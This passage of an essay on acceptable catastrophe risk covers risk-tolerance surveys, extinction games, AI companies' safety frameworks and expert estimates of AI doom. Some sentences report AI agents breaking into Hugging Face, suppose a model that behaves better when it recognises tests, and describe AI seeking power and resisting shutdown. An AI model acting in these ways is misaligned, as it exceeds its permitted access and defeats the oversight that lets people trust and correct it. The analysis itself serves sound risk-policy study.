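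Other answers were plain misunderstandings. One person who accepted a 100% risk expected to travel the world afterwards talking about being cured. Another named a limit of 60% and then told the interviewer they would most likely refuse. Kratka, Ubel and colleagues record in *HIV Cure Research* that three people each gave two different limits, two of them 50% and 99%. Twenty-two people are too few to establish how common each explanation is, but their interviews show that people can give the same number on a form out of generosity, fear or confusion.

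Some people are probably willing to risk their lives for others. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 41% of respondents without HIV and 71% of those with it said that if they had less than six months to live, they would join a hazardous trial to help find a cure. But a person willing to die so that 99 others could be cured has not agreed to a technology that might kill all 100, because offering one's own life is very different from letting someone risk other people's.

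People also become less willing to accept risk as the question becomes more specific. *The Importance of Social Engagement in the Development of an HIV Cure*, a review of such studies, includes a survey in Thailand about trials that interrupt treatment. 88% of respondents said they would join a trial that lasted until the virus returned, but only 68% would join one that let the virus stay active for longer. Relias Media's *Patients with HIV More Likely to Take Medication Described as ‘Cure’* reports that 454 people with HIV were more willing to take a drug when researchers described it as a "cure" than when they spoke of remission.

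### Choosing for oneself and for everyone

The Boston patients and the Queensland sample provide only weak evidence that people are more cautious about shared risks than personal ones. Nearly three-quarters of the patients would take a 1% risk of death for a cure, while half of the Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. But the patients were already ill and would decide for themselves, and the two groups also differed in nationality, in the benefits offered and in the wording of the questions.

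A fair test would offer the same benefit and the same 1% risk to randomly assigned groups. One group would consider a separate risk for each person, and another would consider a single risk for everyone. Some people would choose only for themselves and others for strangers. *Collective Decision-Making Under Extinction Risk* proposes a similar experiment in which people play a game with a risk of extinction, either alone or in a group whose members must cooperate to reduce the danger. Such an experiment could show whether people become more reckless when they share responsibility, but not what risk they would accept for billions of strangers.

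Psychologists have studied whether people prefer one large accident to many small ones. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain rescue. They offered another group the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die in one option and, in the other, a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would, and 78% chose the gamble.

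The second group preferred a risk of losing everyone to the certain loss of 400, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. The first group made the catastrophe-averse choice, although both groups were given the same numbers. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of this kind and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Regulators who draw steep F–N lines therefore can't assume that the public shares their extra dislike of large accidents.

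### Games that end early

Laboratory games avoid one weakness of surveys because players win or lose real money. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people made 100 choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery had an even chance of paying a penny. The risky lottery had a 47.5% chance of paying ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction", which meant earning nothing more. After an extinction, some players kept what they had already won and others lost it all.

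Players who keep their winnings do best by playing safe for the first 56 rounds and taking the risk in the last 44, when they have less to lose in later earnings. A risky choice pays an average of 4.25 pence more than a safe one, but has a 5% chance of cutting off all later earnings. The average gain equals the expected loss when those later earnings are worth 85 pence, because 5% of 85 is 4.25. Only about 10% of people who followed this plan would survive to the end.

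Players who stand to lose everything have no winnings to protect at first, so they should start with some risky choices and become more careful as their winnings grow. About 67% of people who played this way would survive.

The real players understood the difference surprisingly well. Those who kept their winnings took more risks as the end approached, though they were still too cautious, and 23% of them survived. Those who could lose everything took fewer risks as the end approached, and 57% survived, which was not significantly different from the survival rate under the best strategy.

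People can evidently respond sensibly to a permanent loss when the rules are simple and the odds are known. But the game had a known last round, which made recklessness near the end sensible. Humanity has no fixed final round, so the game is more like the situation of an old person considering a risky launch. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and players who went extinct suffered no harm outside the game.

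Players did worse when they had to decide how much safety to buy. In a later experiment, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, the risk varied among 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and players could pay two pence to halve it for one round. Paying removed five percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk, and players spent too much on reducing the small risks.

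This fits earlier research on small probabilities, which Maier and colleagues review. People usually give an unlikely event too much weight when they read its odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience, because they rarely see it happen. The same people may therefore be too cautious when a survey states a 1% risk and complacent in ordinary life.

### Dividing money between dangers

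A society that faces several extinction risks has to survive all of them, which makes it harder to spend money well. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million between preventing three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its chance. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened.

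The chance of surviving every danger is the product of the separate chances. Suppose there are two dangers, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first chance to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% gives 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. Adding 5 percentage points to the lower chance therefore helps more than adding 40 to the higher one.

The 2,072 participants spread their money too evenly. They noticed which risks the money would reduce most, but gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. Describing the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help, and neither did showing how many times the money would multiply each chance of survival. In that last version, 59% of participants failed a check of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.

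This mistake matters much less for smaller risks. In an online discussion of the study, Elga calculated that if the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is only 10% more valuable than the same improvement to the second. He agreed that the difference is modest when every risk is below 10%. The study is therefore weak evidence that governments are wasting money on real dangers, especially because the participants were not policymakers. It still seems sensible, as Elga and colleagues suggest, to show people complete plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, instead of asking them to judge one danger at a time.

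### Whether the answers should set a limit

Surveys give people a choice, which the people in Starr's evidence from past behaviour often didn't have. But respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and few have thought about the question before. An official looking for a limit in these studies could find support for one in 53 million a year, for something below 1%, or, by misusing the HIV survey, for 10%.

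Researchers could test whether the percentages in their questions affect people's answers. The Queensland team could ask one random group about a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another about a delay that cuts it from 0.05% to 0.005%, which prevents only a hundredth as many expected deaths. If 80% of each group supported the delay, people would be expressing a general wish for caution, and their answers couldn't be used to choose between a limit of 1% and one of 0.01%.

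Even then, the surveys would be useful for other decisions. Specialists should estimate the danger, but they shouldn't decide what would be worth it, because people know better than any expert whether they want 20 more years of life and how long they would wait for them. People can also say whom they trust to decide. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll preferred international scientific organisations and government regulators to the companies developing AI.

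If people voted on the acceptable risk, the result would depend on the voting rule. If half the population refuses a 1% risk, a simple majority might allow slightly less than 1%, while a rule that required two-thirds or nine-tenths to agree would probably set a lower limit. Australians are only about 0.3% of the people who would share the risk. Future generations can't be asked, and the experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that living people may forget to consider them.

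Public opinion could have a more limited role, like that of patients' consent in medical trials. According to aidsmap, the researchers who interviewed people with HIV insisted that patients' willingness to die did not justify relaxing the ethical rules for trials. A trial needs its patients' consent, but an ethics committee can still forbid it. Governments could likewise treat widespread public refusal of a catastrophic risk as a strong reason to stop, without treating widespread acceptance as enough to go ahead.

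## Limits set by AI companies and governments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define those thresholds by estimates of risk or by a model's abilities, safeguards or deployment setting. A company could therefore keep the promise without naming a probability of disaster, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all left one out.

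### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A month after the summit, Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies should first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which model abilities would exceed it. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a successful biological attack. If 50 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and the model's full help would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, the model without safeguards adds a risk of about 0.5% a year, which is 50 times the limit. To meet the limit, the company must stop 98% of those people from getting help.

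With 50 attackers, the model crosses the capability threshold when it raises each one's chance of success by more than 1 in 500,000. No test could detect such a small difference, so the company would have to choose a task that roughly marks that level, such as correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The choice would involve a lot of guesswork, but outsiders could see which assumptions the company had made.

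Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to start by setting a limit on risk. Measuring different dangers in expected deaths lets a company check that it isn't allowing far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A limit on risk also leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, while a list of required safeguards may soon be out of date. Finally, a company that has set a limit has to act on its risk estimates.

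The main objection is that the estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model will also be tempted to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the total. But this can compound mistakes. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their stage, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

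Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They expect the thresholds to deserve more weight as risk estimates improve, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

Whoever sets a threshold must also decide what period and which dangers it covers. A 12-month limit would suit a company's business year but miss a weapon that takes several years to build. If each danger has its own limit, each limit has to be stricter than a single limit on all of them together. American rocket regulators used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined.

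### Severity without probability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks differ in most details, but they usually name a dangerous ability and describe the safeguards it requires.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. It dropped political persuasion from its own because the likely harm didn't meet its definition of severe.

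Each danger has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and must have safeguards even while developing a Critical one.

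The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that any company whose model crosses one make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For known weapons, the company should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

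California law defines catastrophic risk, and xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, quoted that definition in its framework. The table compares it with the companies' definitions.

| Document | Harm covered | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" risks, for each company to define | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
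| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | None |
| California's law | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |

California's figure of 50 people happens to match the one HSE uses for British industrial sites, but HSE also limits how often such an accident may happen. Under California's definition, a 1-in-10 risk and a 1-in-1,000 risk might both count as catastrophic, and the definition doesn't specify whether a company with either risk may go ahead.

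*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and every company, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from comparing a young industry with older ones. The scores measure written promises, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires.

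A strong argument that a system is safe can be more useful than a risk figure that nobody believes. Some other industries already rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. British nuclear operators have written them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term without following much of the method. An aircraft is considered safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The paper argues that AI safety cases rely too heavily on failing to find a problem in the finished model. It also expects a safety case to state an acceptable level of risk, so AI companies that write one still need a threshold.

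### Why a refusal rate is not a probability of harm

xAI did publish numbers in December 2025. It would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. That test compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The 5% in the first limit is the share of restricted questions on a list that a model answers, not a level of risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a similar measure for a broader set of criminal requests, the share that the model answered when it should have refused. Such a rate depends on which questions the list's writers choose. A model that answers 10 of 100 restricted questions fails xAI's limit. If the list also included 150 crude questions that the model always refuses, its answer rate would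 fall to 4%, and it would pass without being any safer.

The rate also leaves out how many people want to do harm, how often they try, and how much an answer helps them. Suppose the same 50 would-be attackers use a model that answers exactly 5% of restricted questions, and an answer raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If each of them asks once, the added risk is about 1 in 4,000 a year. If they each ask in 50 different ways, and the attempts are independent, 92% of them will get help and the risk rises to about 1 in 220. With only five attackers who each ask once, it would be 1 in 40,000.

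The honesty limit is even harder to connect to a catastrophe. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning AI that pursues dangerous goals of its own. That seems right, since a model could tell the truth on the test and still be capable of enormous harm. The essay also says that xAI played down a coding model's MASK results because few people would use it as a general assistant, although the limit contained no such exception.

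In June, xAI (2026) replaced its numerical limits with a promise to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and proceed only if the risk is "acceptable". In principle this is an improvement, because xAI now intends to estimate harm instead of counting answers. But it doesn't publish the level at which a risk stops being acceptable, so outsiders can no longer tell whether it breaks its own limit. Stelling and colleagues had argued for explicit limits partly because people can see when a company weakens them.

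### How small additions become a large risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to some baseline. It is often the right measure, because people could commit cyberattacks and make biological weapons before AI existed. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also warn that nobody has settled on the baseline, which could be the world without AI, with the AI already on sale, or with the systems competitors are about to release.

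The choice matters a great deal when companies release one model after another. Suppose the annual chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% without AI, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk at the time of its release.

| Releases so far | Added by the latest release | Total annual risk | Risk over 50 years at that level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
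| 0 | – | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 points | 0.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 points | 0.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 1.1% | 42% |

Each release meets the rule, but ten of them together make the annual risk eleven times as high. The increase is the same whether one company makes all ten releases or two rivals alternate, each truthfully saying that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the other's last one.

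A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, and companies already use one for some purposes. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. The companies use these baselines to decide when a model counts as dangerous. But when OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether its safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other companies' models, which changes as new models are released.

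But a fixed baseline can overstate the risk from new releases. If ten companies release equally capable models, an attacker needs only one of them, so the tenth release may add almost no risk. Comparing each model with the world of 2021 would count the same danger ten times. A regulator could both judge each release by the risk it adds and cap the total, much like the budget for 100 risky projects. No single company can enforce such a cap, because it doesn't control the others' releases.

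### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

The last of these conditions is the most important. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 98% of would-be attackers and a careless rival's stop 50%. If attackers try both models, and their chances with each are independent, 51% get help. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still be slightly more protective than its rival, but then about 75% of attackers would get help. The clause is therefore reasonable if OpenAI applies it strictly, making big reductions only if most of the people it stopped were getting help from the rival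 anyway. OpenAI would judge for itself whether that is true.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. A careless company can lower the standard for the others without persuading anyone that the danger is acceptable.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was firmer than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

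Anthropic (2026) explained that three problems had combined. First, capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections it might eventually need, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, were probably impossible for one company to achieve.

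The ambiguity weakens one argument for capability thresholds, which is that they are easier to check than risk. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted on its policy's web page that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A threshold that depends on judgment can still be useful, but it loses part of its advantage over a probability estimate.

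Anthropic also argued that if it paused while careless developers continued, the world might become less safe. It now makes firm promises about delay only in two situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
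- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a commitment to pause would disadvantage Anthropic most. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

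The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's new policy, points out that the company could always revise its rules and had warned that it might do so if others didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the essay objected that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change.

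Both are partly right. Anthropic kept the power to revise the policy, but a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had become hard to keep. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers carry on, had not yet arisen. Its argument about rivals may still be correct, depending on whether its presence makes other developers safer or only makes everyone hurry.

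The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall level of risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to a break-even calculation than anything in the earlier versions. Anthropic says the reports quantify risk, but it has set no figure to compare the results against. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether an assessment is adequate.

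### OpenAI reaches the edge of its limit

OpenAI's strictest rule requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until the company has specified good enough safeguards. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

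The first hard case under this rule came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the threshold. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued.

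Whether that followed the rule depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical, and the framework allows development to resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards. But a company that can't tell whether it has passed a limit has little margin of safety, and OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided they were enough. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier said that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical models.

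Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described further safeguards. The company was responding to Astra and to a separate incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A threshold that makes a company use that much more computing power has some effect, even if it doesn't stop development. But a company that rewrites a limit while one of its models may be crossing it has a strong incentive to make the new limit easier to meet.

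### Agreed limits on capability

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities that would apply to every laboratory, so none could use less careful rivals as an excuse. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction. Laboratories can calculate perplexity precisely, which would avoid the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. But it does not measure the severity or probability of a possible disaster, so someone would still have to decide what level is too dangerous.

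On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan's objections are a good reason to combine several measures, though a more complicated agreement would be harder to check.

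### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider such a limit useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but too crude for deciding which are safe. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, leave a margin of safety, and go ahead only if the risks meet the criteria. These rules have the structure of a risk threshold, but the code leaves each company to choose the number. xAI's June framework uses the code's terms almost throughout.

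California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. The largest fine for a violation is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the state considers catastrophic.

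Neither government has chosen an acceptable probability. That may be sensible while the estimates are poor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds unsolved problems at every stage of managing these risks, including the choice of criteria. But not choosing one leaves the decision to companies that profit from a release, as Koessler and colleagues warned.

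The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would set the limit on acceptable risk at zero. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Its supporters would only have to believe that no benefit could justify the risk, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

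A ban on superintelligence would still need a capability threshold, because officials must be able to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finishes building it. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. A broad definition of the precursors would ban useful products that carry little risk of catastrophe, while a narrow one could let a company come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law. The law would also apply only within its jurisdiction, so the chance of a catastrophe would fall to zero only if other countries enforced the same ban.

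## Whether catastrophe probabilities can be estimated well enough

Every limit on risk except a ban requires an estimate of that risk. A rule against risks above one in a million achieves little if nobody can tell whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a hundred.

### What failure-free tests can prove

The most direct way to estimate a risk is to run the activity many times and count the failures. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a large n gives an upper bound of about

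p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. An aircraft fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would take 60 years to complete them.

If an AI company tests its model with 100,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, ten million such requests from real users would produce about 300 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them could pass all 100,000 and still fail more often with real users.

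Nobody can run trials for extinction. Our survival for the 81 years since the first atomic bomb would rule out only an extinction risk from nuclear weapons above about 4% a year, even if we ignore that nobody would be here to record it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

People who claim that a risk is extremely low therefore have to rely mainly on calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

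P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The full risk is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure. As with the engineers' estimate for the medical technology, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

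The chance that a risk analysis is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Even without calculation errors, the model itself can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

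The supernova argument for the safety of Brookhaven's collider took about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no group of people is reliable enough to justify.

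A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk from error. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the risk from error falls to one in a billion. Most of that benefit disappears if both arguments depend on the same doubtful assumption.

A risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, which answers the objection that uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. By the same reasoning, people who put the chance of doom at 99% should lower their estimate, while those who put it at 10% should barely change theirs. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to the possibility that they are wrong. Someone who thought this was 90% likely should still raise the report's estimate from one in a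 billion to about one in 10 million.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed makes the strictest limits almost impossible to meet. Suppose a laboratory's argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. To satisfy Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion, the laboratory would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a trillion even if the argument was flawed.

### What experts estimate for AI

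AI has no long safety record or settled theory from which to calculate the risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those contacted. The survey randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

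*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study of 272 experts from 37 countries, involving MIT's FutureTech group. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, and each expert rated only those they knew about.

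The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The experts considered one scenario in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Individual researchers gave their own figures that autumn. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed the warning. In October Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate than Hubinger's (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026).

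| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same survey, 661 others | The same, because people can't control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same survey, 655 others | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
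| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
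| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | No limit | About 50% |

The 21.5% is for a much milder event than extinction. At $10 million per statistical life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, not a million. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate that combined chance, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

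The 2023 answers are inconsistent. Human failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the group asked about the narrower possibility gave a median twice as high as the group asked about the broader one. The wording apparently changed what people imagined.

Those researchers also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

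Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did no better than specialists at predicting AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. Across the 38 questions with known answers, though, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk, so we can't use it to decide whose risk estimates to trust.

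### Why experts disagree

Another project brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to persuade each other despite prizes for accuracy.

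Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found one cluster of beliefs in which AI is a tool that people can switch off, and another in which it is an agent that may resist. About 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to study them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

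Experts also disagree about how people would respond. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to make governments act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Survey estimates also depend on who responds and how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential, while Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. People gave much lower answers if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

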